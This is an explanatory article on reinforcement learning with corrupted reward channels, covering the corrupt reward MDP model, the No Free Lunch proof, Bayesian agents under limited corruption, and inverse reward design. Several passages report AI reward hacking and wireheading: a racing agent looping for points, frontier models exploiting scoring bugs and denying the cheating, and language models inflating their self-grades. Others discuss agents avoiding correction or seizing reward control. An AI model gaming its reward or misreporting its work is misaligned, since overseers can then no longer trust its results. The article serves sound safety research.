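# Reinforcement learning with corrupted reward channels

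## True reward, observed reward and the corrupt reward decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a number, the reward. The designers set up the reward to be high when the agent does what they want and low when it does not. But the agent has access only to the number, not to what the designers want, and the number comes from a sensor, a piece of code or a human supervisor, any of which can be wrong. If the errors are systematic, the reward channel is corrupt, and an agent that learns flawlessly from the reward may learn to do something useless. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalized this problem mathematically.

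In a simple example, a house robot can be in the hall, the kitchen or the shower, and each place is a *state*. At every time step the robot takes an *action*, which is to stay put or go to one of the other two places. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action, and in this house the robot always arrives where it was heading. Each state has a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is 0.1 in the hall, which has a little dust to pick up, 0.8 in the kitchen, which has dirty dishes, and 0 in the shower. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action, such as "go to the kitchen and stay there". States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A robot that doesn't know the transition probabilities or rewards at first tries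 the places, estimates the reward in each, and ends up in the kitchen.

Now suppose that water in the shower short-circuits the reward sensor, so that it reads 1 there. The robot tries the shower, records a 1, and stays there, even though its learning method is working correctly. The 1 is the *observed reward* of the shower, and the 0 that the designers would have given it is the *true reward*.

### Four ways for a reward to go wrong

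Everitt and colleagues open their paper with four examples, including the robot in the shower. Only one of the four, about a boat, comes from an actual experiment, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It lost every race, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

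In another example, an intelligent agent takes over its own reward channel and sets the reward to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the word to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954. Rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food.

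The remaining example has no reward sensor. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Everitt and colleagues imagine a robot that misperceives the human's actions in one particular state, and work through an example with two states. In state 2, the robot always sees the human make the move that favours state 2. The human may prefer state 2, or may prefer state 1 and keep trying to return to it, succeeding half the time, while something about state 2 garbles the robot's view of the attempts. Both explanations predict the same observations. A robot that considers garbling the less likely explanation will settle in state 2, which is the worst possible outcome if the human prefers state 1.

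These faults are quite different. The boat's score counter worked as programmed, and the mistake was taking the score as the goal, whereas the shower breaks a sensor that would otherwise have worked. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "reward tampering" only for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, which excludes the gaming of a badly chosen reward. Africa and Ting draw a similar distinction because the two faults need different repairs. Designers can fix a badly chosen reward by choosing a better one, but to prevent wireheading they need a design in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal. Everitt and colleagues call all these faults *reward corruption* because they ask what an agent can still learn when the observed reward may be false, whatever the cause. Their model therefore gives no guidance on which repair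 a given fault needs.

Three of the four examples were thought experiments in 2017, but reward corruption has since been documented in more real systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a group that tests AI models, describes systems from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, and that disavowed such cheating when asked about it. Africa and Ting deliberately produced wireheading by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer, with the grade serving as the reward. On a summarisation task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when an external score supplied the reward.

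In another condition of the experiment, the models graded themselves but the grade did not affect the reward. Self-grades on summarisation then exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that the models would have shown anyway, and control of the reward added the rest. The reward channel was also about as easy to control as possible, since a model only had to write down a high number.

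### From delusion boxes to corrupt rewards

Theorists had worked on wireheading for some years before 2017. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an idealised agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's inputs and that the agent can program as it likes. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to such a box existing, and let m be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·m + (1 − P), because the reward in a world without a box is at most 1. The agent therefore prefers to use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − m). For m = 0.5 that threshold is two thirds, and an agent that has explored its surroundings well can easily become that sure.

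The 2017 model is based on a distinction that Everitt and Hutter (2016) drew in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* between an inner reward and the reward the agent receives. A principal, such as a chess referee, observes the state of the world and issues the inner reward. Each state has a "self-delusion function" that converts the inner reward into the one the agent receives. If a chess program has rewired its sensor to report a win, the function for that state returns 1 whatever the referee decided.

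That model was narrow in two respects. The agent made a single choice and received a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter assumed that the reward arrives intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The second assumption let them design an agent with no incentive to tamper and then rely on it receiving correct rewards. But a reward can be wrong without any tampering, as when a robot wanders into a shower.

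The push to drop the assumption came from engineering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, argued that unintended reward is a general problem, not one limited to very intelligent machines. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more of them. Amodei and colleagues attributed the problem to general causes, including imperfect perception of the goal and proxies that stop tracking the goal once an agent optimises them. They considered capping the reward but observed that a cap would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. The 2017 model supports this, since the problem remains even though every reward lies between 0 and 1.

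Everitt and colleagues took the distinction between true and observed reward from the wireheading literature and the wider range of faults from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They let the agent act over many time steps and measured its performance by how much true reward it loses. This let them prove what various agents can and cannot achieve, and compare two ways of limiting the damage: cross-checking rewards against other sources, and choosing partly at random.

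### The formal model

A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) is an ordinary MDP with one extra part. It consists of six items, μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩:

- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- R is a finite set of possible rewards, all between 0 and 1.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- Ṙ(s) is the true reward of state s.
- C is the corruption function. It takes a state and a true reward, and returns an observed reward.

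A dot marks what is true and a hat marks what the agent observes, so ṙ is a true reward and r̂ an observed one. The observed reward of a state is

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

The range from 0 to 1 is only a convenience. Everitt and colleagues note in the conference version of the paper that their results hold more generally.

In the robot's shower, the sensor reads 1 whatever the true reward is, so C(shower, r) = 1 for every r. In the kitchen, the observed reward equals the true reward, so C(kitchen, r) = r. In the boat race, C raises the observed reward above the true reward of 0 on the loop in the lagoon and leaves the reward unchanged on most of the rest of the track. C can also represent wireheading if the description of a state includes the condition of the reward channel. "In the kitchen with the sensor rewired" is then a different state from "in the kitchen". Enlarging the set of states in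 this way also covers rewards that depend on actions, such as the grades that Africa and Ting's models wrote for themselves.

The corruption function in the shower example destroys information, because an observed 1 is compatible with any true reward. Other corruption functions preserve it. A sensor with crossed wires that reports 1 − r is also wrong nearly everywhere, but anyone who knew about the wires could recover the true reward by subtracting the reading from 1. Everitt and colleagues set such cases aside, because designers who know exactly how the observed reward relates to the true one can define an uncorrupted reward and use that. They study an agent that does not know C.

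The agent chooses each action based on its history of states, actions and observed rewards. This history does not include the true rewards. To the agent, the environment is an ordinary MDP with reward function R̂, and a standard algorithm will solve that MDP well.

The agent's problem may be easier in this model than in reality, because the model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, that the number of states is finite, and that the corruption function does not change over time. Everitt and colleagues list removing each of these assumptions as an open question.

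### Why noise averages out and corruption does not

Rewards in practice are often noisy, and reinforcement learning handles this well. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) sets out the usual assumption that a noisy reward is unbiased, meaning its average over many draws equals the true reward. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward to expect from each action in each state. If rewards are unbiased and some technical conditions hold, these estimates converge to the correct values, with an error of order 1/√T after T steps.

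Suppose the kitchen sensor is noisy and reads 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half. The true reward is 0.8, so each reading is off by 0.2. The shower sensor reads 1 on every visit, although the true reward there is 0. If the robot averages its readings, the errors change as follows.

| Number of visits | Typical error of the average, noisy kitchen | Error of the average, corrupt shower |
|---|---|---|
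| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1 |

After 10,000 identical readings, the robot has strong statistical reason to trust the reward it observes in the shower, but that reward is as wrong as it was at the start.

The agent's own behaviour widens the gap between observed and true reward, because it returns to states where it has observed high rewards. Repeat visits correct for noise by bringing down the average of a state whose reward was high by chance, but they don't bring down the average of a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues ran Q-learning on a grid of 25 tiles with one goal tile (true reward 0.9), one corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0) and a reward of 0.1 on the empty tiles. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, the algorithm had an observed reward of 0.923 per step and a true reward of 0.0085, less than a tenth of what it would have received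 by staying on an empty tile.

Some problems fall in between. Maity and Mitra study one in which each reading has a fixed probability ε, below one half, of being replaced by an arbitrary number. Most readings from any given state are then still genuine, so a learner can discard the extremes and average the rest. An error of order √ε remains, and they prove that no method can avoid it. In the robot's shower, every reading is false, so the learner has no genuine readings to recover.

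### Regret, and worlds that look the same

If observed reward can mislead the agent, it can mislead anyone who uses it to judge the agent. Everitt and colleagues therefore score agents by true reward. Let Ġₜ(μ, π, s₀) be the total true reward that policy π can expect to collect in the CRMDP μ up to time t, starting from state s₀. The *regret* of π is its shortfall against the best policy for that same μ:

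Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) = max over π′ of Ġₜ(μ, π′, s₀) − Ġₜ(μ, π, s₀).

Suppose the robot starts in the hall, where it collects a reward of 0.1, and then takes ten steps. Going to the kitchen and staying there gives a true total of 8.1. Going to the shower gives an observed total of 10.1 but a true total of 0.1, so the regret is 8.

The agent knows only that its environment belongs to a *class* of CRMDPs. The designers specify sets of possible transition functions, true reward functions and corruption functions, and the class contains every combination. The agent's *worst-case regret* is the largest regret it suffers in any member of the class. This severe standard is appropriate for cases like the boat race and the shower, where the agent sought out exactly the corrupt states. It would be too severe if corrupt states were scattered at random.

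Here are three possible worlds for the robot. In all of them the sensor reads 0.1 in the hall, 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, so the robot can't tell them apart however much it explores.

| World | True reward, kitchen | True reward, shower | Regret of staying in the kitchen | Regret of staying in the shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shower is corrupt | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Nothing is corrupt | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
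| The kitchen is corrupt | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

If only the first two worlds are possible, the kitchen is the safer choice, with a worst-case regret of 2 compared with 8 for the shower. If the third is also possible, the kitchen's worst-case regret rises to 10 and the shower becomes the safer choice, although the robot has observed nothing new. The ranking depends on which corruption functions the designers rule out. Everitt and colleagues proved that if they rule out none, no agent can learn what to do.

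## Corruption without limits: why no agent can learn

If the designers don't rule out any form of corruption, any state may have any true reward, and the sensor there may turn that reward into any reading. Everitt and colleagues proved that every agent then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible agent. They called this a No Free Lunch theorem, after older results about search and learning algorithms.

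In the exact statement, the possible rewards are evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Let 𝓜 be a class of CRMDPs that allows every true reward function and every corruption function on those levels. Then for every policy π, every starting state s₀ and every number of steps t,

Reg(𝓜, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max over π′ of Reg(𝓜, π′, s₀, t).

The left side is the worst-case regret of π, and the right side is half the largest worst-case regret of any policy. The policy π may be random, and it may depend on everything observed so far and on all the transition probabilities, given in advance.

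The bound holds for every t, so more experience doesn't help. Theorists usually say that an agent learns if its regret per step shrinks towards zero as t grows. In a house where the robot can go anywhere and stay there, the largest possible regret is 1 per step. Every policy therefore risks losing at least half a unit of reward per step, however long it runs. (If the agent's actions make no difference to where it ends up, both sides of the inequality are zero and the theorem is empty.)

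### The proof

The proof pairs each possible world with a reversed twin that produces the same observations. Take the robot's house with the faulty shower sensor, and call this world μ. To build the twin, μ⁻, first reverse the true reward of every state:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s).

Because the reward levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the reversed rewards are also allowed. Next, change the corruption function so that it undoes the reversal before doing whatever it did in μ:

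C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x).

The observed reward in the twin is then C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s)), the same as in μ. For the house, the two worlds look like this.

| Place | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in μ | True reward in μ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the twin environment, the designers want the robot to stand in the shower. The shower sensor is right, and the sensors in the hall and the kitchen are wrong. This preference is unusual, but the class of environments includes it.

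Both worlds generate the same observed histories with the same probabilities, so a policy behaves the same way in both. At each step the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, and over t steps they add up to t:

Ġₜ(μ, π, s₀) + Ġₜ(μ⁻, π, s₀) = t.

This count leaves out the reward in the starting state, which every policy receives and which cancels out of the regret.

Now write B(μ) for the largest total that any policy can expect in μ, and W(μ) for the smallest. Whatever does worst in μ does best in the twin, so B(μ⁻) = t − W(μ). The regret of π is B(μ) − Ġₜ(μ, π, s₀) in the first world and t − W(μ) − Ġₜ(μ⁻, π, s₀) in the second. When the two are added, the t cancels:

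Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) + Reg(μ⁻, π, s₀, t) = B(μ) − W(μ).

The right side doesn't depend on π. It is the gap between the best and worst policies in μ, which is also the largest regret possible there. Since the two regrets add up to this gap, one of them must be at least half of it. Over ten steps in the house, the gap is 8.

| Policy for ten steps | True total in μ | True total in μ⁻ | Regret in μ | Regret in μ⁻ |
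|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen throughout | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Shower throughout | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Hall throughout | 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Five steps in the kitchen, five in the shower | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

To finish the proof, we choose the μ in the class with the largest gap. In the house example, this could be a world where the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. The gap is then 10, so every policy has a regret of at least 5 in either that world or its twin.

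### Two states behind the same readings

The smallest example has two states, A and B, and an agent that can stay or switch at every step. The sensor reads 1 in A and 0 in B. In one world the sensor is right, so the true rewards are (1, 0), and in the other it reverses the rewards, so the true ones are (0, 1).

Suppose the agent spends a fraction p of its time in A. The fraction is the same in both worlds because the readings are the same. The agent loses 1 − p per step in the first world and p per step in the second, so its worst-case loss is the larger of the two. An agent that trusts the sensor (p = 1) or assumes the opposite of every reading (p = 0) may lose 1 per step. The worst-case loss is smallest at p = ½, where the agent loses one half per step in either world.

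The factor of two in the theorem is therefore tight for two states. If the true rewards are a and b, both between 0 and 1, an agent that divides its time equally between the states loses |a − b|/2 per step, which is at most 1/2, while the worst agent can lose 1. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), illustrates a similar result with an agent that alternates between two states. Such an agent achieves the best possible guarantee by ignoring its reward signal.

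With more states, the worst-case loss is larger than the minimum the theorem guarantees. Suppose the sensor in the robot's three-room house gives the same reading everywhere, whatever the true rewards are. The robot's movements then can't depend on the true rewards, and there is at least one room where it spends, on average, at most a third of its time. If that room has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0, the robot loses at least two thirds of the available reward. Choosing a room at random at every step keeps the worst-case loss to two thirds, and no strategy can do better. With n rooms that are all one step apart, the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 1 − 1/n of the available reward, so with 100 rooms every robot risks losing at least 99 per cent.

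### How little the proof needs

The theorem assumes a class with every reward function and every corruption function, but the proof uses only the world with the largest gap and its reversed counterpart. The same bound would hold for a class containing only those two worlds.

Turner proved this directly for agents that don't know which reward function is the true one. Turner measures *proportional regret*, the agent's loss divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. If the set of possible reward functions contains a function and a reversed copy of it, even if the copy is also stretched or shifted, then every policy has a proportional regret of at least one half for one of the two. The only condition is that the agent's choices affect the reward.

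Many restrictions that sound substantial therefore don't help the agent. In the two-state example, the designers may know that exactly one state is good and that the sensor is either right everywhere or reversed everywhere. This excludes nearly every world in the original class, but the agent still can't guarantee losing less than half. Additional feedback doesn't help by itself either. Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to decoupled feedback, where the agent can receive reports about states other than the one it is in. Reports that are all wrong in a consistent way look the same as reports that are all correct.

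A more promising restriction is to prefer simple explanations, which is the usual way round No Free Lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this preference fails for a closely related problem, in which a program tries to infer what a human wants from the human's behaviour. The program has to guess both the human's reward function and the human's "planner", the process, rational or not, that turns that reward function into behaviour. A human who competently pursues a reward R behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite of R and is perversely bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann treat ignorance of the reward function as equivalent to arbitrary corruption and extend the half-of-maximum bound to this case. They then argue that the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible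 one, since it takes only two extra minus signs to describe.

The same reasoning applies to a corrupt sensor. Describing the twin takes two short extra instructions, one to reverse the true reward and another to undo the reversal in the sensor. A preference for simplicity would rank an honest sensor ahead of a reversed one only by the length of those instructions. That may be enough for an agent that needs good odds, but it gives no worst-case guarantee, because the twin is still possible.

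A restriction on corruption helps only if it rules out one twin and not the other. If a world has an accurate sensor, its twin has a false reading in every state except those where the true reward is exactly one half. A limit on the number of corrupt states would exclude that twin, although other pairs of worlds could still prevent learning.

Information can also come from outside the reward channel. Turner shows that the bound of one half no longer applies if a supervisor can later replace the agent's policy with the right one. If the agent can always return to its starting state, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γⁿ. Here n is the number of steps before the correction plus the number needed to return, and γ is a discount factor that makes each step count slightly less than the one before. For γ = 0.99 and n = 20, the bound is about 18 per cent. Turner calls the assumption of perfect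 correction optimistic, since an agent may act to avoid being corrected. The result also requires mistakes to be reversible, since a supervisor can't help an agent that has already entered a dead end.

### The worst case and the average

Everitt and colleagues summarise the theorem more loosely in their conclusions, writing that without some assumption about the corruption "no agent can outperform a random agent". *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests language models on a game where swapped payouts and a lying scorekeeper produce identical histories. It likewise describes the theorem as showing that no strategy beats guessing.

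As a claim about the worst case, this is true in the three-room house but not in general. Suppose there are two states and ten actions, one leading to A and nine to B. An agent that picks actions at random spends a tenth of its time in A, so it loses 0.9 per step on average if A is the good state. An agent that knows where the actions lead can divide its time equally and lose no more than 0.5 per step on average, whichever state is good. The theorem limits how good any agent's guarantee can be, but some agents can still have better guarantees than others.

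The summary is correct as a claim about averages if each world is exactly as probable as its twin. For every policy, the true totals in the two worlds add up to t, so their average is t/2. This holds for a careful agent, a random one and one that deliberately seeks low readings.

This is much closer to the original No Free Lunch theorems. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains that these theorems show all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. For example, when the goal is to find low values, an algorithm that goes downhill does better on some problems than one that goes uphill, but does worse by the same total amount on the rest. In Wolpert's search problems, however, the algorithm gets a correct value for every point it tries and is uncertain only about the points it has not yet tried, whereas an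 agent in an unrestricted CRMDP can visit every state a million times without finding out the true reward of any of them.

An average also depends on the probabilities used to compute it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, criticise the uniform distribution as unmotivated and say it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Their example is a person who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. If all eight possible sequences over three days are equally probable, the first two breakfasts provide no information about the third, and every method of guessing is wrong half the time on average. Wolpert doesn't recommend the uniform distribution either. He uses it to compare algorithms and expose their hidden assumptions.

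Suppose the two-state agent's sensor has a 90 per cent chance of being right and a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. An agent that trusts the sensor can expect a true reward of 0.9 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that divides its time equally between the states. But if the sensor is reversed, the trusting agent gets no true reward, which is the worst possible result. Designers with good grounds for the 90 per cent figure may reasonably accept that risk. The agent can't obtain those grounds from the rewards it observes, because the readings would be the same in either case and the odds stay at nine to one however long it runs.

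### What an unsurprising theorem is good for

Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising. If every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection with the true reward, so an agent should not be expected to learn the true reward from it. They present the theorem as a reason to make precise assumptions about how the two rewards are related and to study what agents can do under each. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) likewise treats CRMDPs as unlearnable in general but learnable under suitable extra assumptions.

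Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a similar lesson from the older theorems. A method that works from data alone must have some built-in bias, and no such method is good for every problem. But they point out that many standard methods use both data and a model chosen by the user, and that theorists can prove such a method does well relative to whatever model it is given. In a CRMDP, the list of corruption functions that the designers consider possible serves as the model.

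The theorem also provides a quick check on any proposed remedy for corrupt rewards. An agent can recover the true reward only if some assumption excludes the reversed twin. Ordinary Q-learning, for example, assumes that readings are correct on average. No amount of reward data can confirm such an assumption, because the twin produces the same readings. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the sensor works or an independent check of what it reports.

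## Agents that treat reward as evidence when only a few states are corrupt

Most sensors work most of the time, and engineers can often be certain that a sensor is right in a few situations. Everitt and colleagues formalized this as an assumption of *limited corruption*. The designers name a set of *safe states*, such as those in which a robot is back in the laboratory, where the observed reward always equals the true reward. The remaining states are *risky*, and at most q of them are corrupt. The agent knows which states are safe, but not which risky ones are corrupt. If q is small, this assumption rules out a world that has the same observed rewards as an uncorrupted one but reversed true rewards.

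Everitt and colleagues also considered the assumption that the observed reward never differs from the true reward by more than some small amount ε. This would make learning easy, because an agent that went to the state with the highest observed reward would lose at most 2ε per step. The observed reward could be ε too high in that state and ε too low in the best one. They rejected this assumption because all four of their motivating examples violate it. In the shower example, the error is 1, the largest possible. Such faults are rare but large, so Everitt and colleagues limited the number of faults but not their size.

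Their second restriction is an *easy environment*, which has three properties:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- In every state, the agent has an action that keeps it there.
- High rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

With n risky states, the third property means that the lowest true reward is at least 1/n, the second lowest at least 2/n, and so on up to the highest, which must be 1. This excludes environments where the search is hopeless because only one state has any true reward and the sensor there wrongly reads 0. The robot's house is not easy in this sense, because two of its three places have a true reward of 0.1 or less. Everitt and colleagues concede that agents in practice can seldom stay wherever they like, as the second property requires. They included it partly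 because a method's failure is more serious if it happens even in an easy environment.

### Two Bayesian agents

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every world it considers possible, called its prior, and revises these probabilities as it makes observations. Let b(μ) be the prior probability of the CRMDP μ, and suppose that every world in the class has a probability above zero. Everitt and colleagues define two agents:

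- The *RL agent* chooses the policy π that maximises Σ b(μ) · Ĝₜ(μ, π, s₀), its expected total *observed* reward up to time t.
- The *CR agent* (for "corrupt reward") chooses the policy that maximises Σ b(μ) · Ġₜ(μ, π, s₀), its expected total *true* reward.

Each sum runs over all the worlds in the class. Computing these policies is usually infeasible, but practical methods approximate them. Q-learning converges to the RL agent's policy in simple settings. Everitt and colleagues regard cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a way to build CR agents. In this game, the human and the agent share a reward function that only the human knows.

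Over a long run, both agents typically explore first and then exploit what they have found. In the robot's house, the RL agent ends up in the shower, where the sensor reads 1. Suppose the CR agent assigns probability p to the shower being corrupt and worthless, and is sure that the kitchen's reading of 0.8 is correct. The shower's expected true reward is then 1 − p, so the CR agent prefers the kitchen when p is above 0.2. It values a high reading only as evidence, so one might expect it to do well when only a few readings are false.

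### How two false readings defeat both agents

Everitt and colleagues proved that the CR agent can do as badly as the RL agent. For any number n of risky states and any q from 2 to n, there is a class of CRMDPs that meets both restrictions and in which, for both agents,

lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) · Reg(𝓜, π, s₀, t) = 1 − 1/n.

No policy could do worse in this class, because every true reward lies between 1/n and 1.

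In an example with six risky states, the agent can move between any two of them in one step. The observed reward rises evenly from 1/6 in state 1 to 1 in state 6.

| State | Observed reward | True reward if nothing is corrupt | True reward if states 1 and 6 are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
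| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

The RL agent visits every state and settles in state 6, as does a CR agent that considers false readings unlikely. If states 1 and 6 are corrupt, both agents collect 1/6 per step instead of the 1 available in state 1, so they lose 5/6 per step for as long as they run. This world satisfies both restrictions, since it has two corrupt states and the same six true rewards in a different order. As in the shower example, further visits don't help. Safe states don't help either, because a reading in one state carries no information about the others.

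The loss grows as the corrupt share of the states shrinks. With 100 risky states, two false readings are 2 per cent of the total, and the agents can lose 0.99 per step.

A more suspicious prior only changes which worlds the CR agent does badly in. If the agent distrusts the highest reading and settles in state 4, it loses 5/6 per step when state 4 is worth 1/6 and state 1 is worth 1. If it is suspicious enough to settle in state 1, it loses 5/6 per step when all the readings are right.

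The swap needs two corrupt states. If only state 6 were corrupt, the other five readings would be right and none of those states would be worth 1. But an easy environment must contain a state worth 1, so the agent could deduce that state 6 is not corrupt. With other readings, one corrupt state can be enough to mislead a CR agent. Suppose all six sensors read 1 and the agent considers state 3 the least likely to be corrupt. It settles in state 3 and loses 5/6 per step if that state is the corrupt one.

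For the CR agent, the theorem also needs a condition on the prior. In at least one world of the class, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has visited every state. If several states tied for the highest, the agent could divide its time among them and limit its worst-case loss. Almost every prior meets the condition, though Everitt and colleagues note that some highly uniform ones may not.

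### Good on average, fragile in the worst case

The CR agent is still rational. By definition it maximises expected true reward under its own prior, so no other policy has a lower expected regret under that prior. Suppose it assigns 95 per cent to the world where nothing is corrupt and 5 per cent to the swapped world. State 6 is then worth about 0.96 per step on average and state 5 about 0.83, so the agent is right to stay in state 6. Its expected loss is about 0.04 per step, but the theorem concerns only its loss in the swapped world, which is 0.83.

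As with the two-state agent whose sensor was probably right, experience can't improve the 5 per cent figure, so the average is only as reliable as the designers' grounds for that figure. One response is to choose a policy that does not depend on it. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) studies a Bayesian agent that is unsure of its prior and looks for a policy that is safe even if an adversary chooses the prior. Such an adversary tends to pick a prior that leaves the agent with several equally good options, the kind of tie that the theorem's condition excludes. Randomising is then a natural defence. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that picks at random among states with high readings can do much better under the same two restrictions.

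### The case for treating reward as evidence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that ordinary reinforcement learning has the wrong mathematical framework. In *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), he treats a reward signal as a human action that provides information about the true reward, and argues that an agent that understood this would not hijack the signal, because hijacking loses information. This argument concerns the agent's motive for tampering, but the six-state agent ends up in the wrong state without having that motive or tampering with anything.

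An agent that treats reward as evidence can still have a motive to tamper with its sensor, depending on how it interprets the evidence. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess program that can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1, and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. If the program takes sensor readings at face value, it can lose on purpose, rewire its sensor to read 1, and conclude from the reading that losing was good. It therefore expects a value of 1 from losing, and chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter showed that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would. Their remedy was to forbid any action after which the agent's forecast of the reading disagrees with its beliefs about the resulting state's value. Rewiring makes a reading of 1 certain, but the program believes there is only a 1/3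 probability that losing is worth 1, so the rule forbids rewiring.

They also considered an agent that models how each state distorts the reward and maximises the undistorted reward, much as the CR agent does. They thought it would probably avoid wireheading, but feared that designers could not specify the distortions properly. The 2017 theorem implies that even with a correct list of the possible distortions, the agent may be unable to tell which one it faces.

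*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) challenges Russell's argument more directly. Suppose people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to seize control of the reward, even though it treats every reward as evidence.

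### Inverse reward design

Reward is more useful as evidence when the agent also knows how it was produced. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to the reward function that a designer writes. The designer chooses a function that works well in the training situations they have in mind, so the agent should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, but as weak evidence about situations the designer never considered.

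In their model, the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let ẇ be the weights the designer really wants and ŵ the ones the designer writes down. Let φ(ŵ) be the average features of the routes that a robot using ŵ would take in the training environment. The probability of writing down ŵ is then

P(ŵ | ẇ) ∝ exp(β · ẇ·φ(ŵ)),

where β expresses how competent the designer is. A set of weights is likely if it leads to behaviour in training that is good by the true weights. Bayes' rule reverses this to give the probability of each possible ẇ. If the training map has no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on any route there, so the written function provides no information about it and the robot stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

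Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors classified every kind of terrain in training the same way, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the robot using inverse reward design headed for a square that both sensors classified as the target. The method also helped when the robot received 50 raw numbers for each square instead of terrain labels. All the methods did much worse when the reward was based on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

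These robots sampled weights from the posterior and chose the route that did best under the worst of them, whereas the CR agent maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward amounts to planning with the average of the possible reward functions, which ignores the uncertainty in the posterior. Taking the worst case separately at each step proved more robust than taking it once for the whole route. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot too cautious, since it avoids even an unfamiliar pot of gold.

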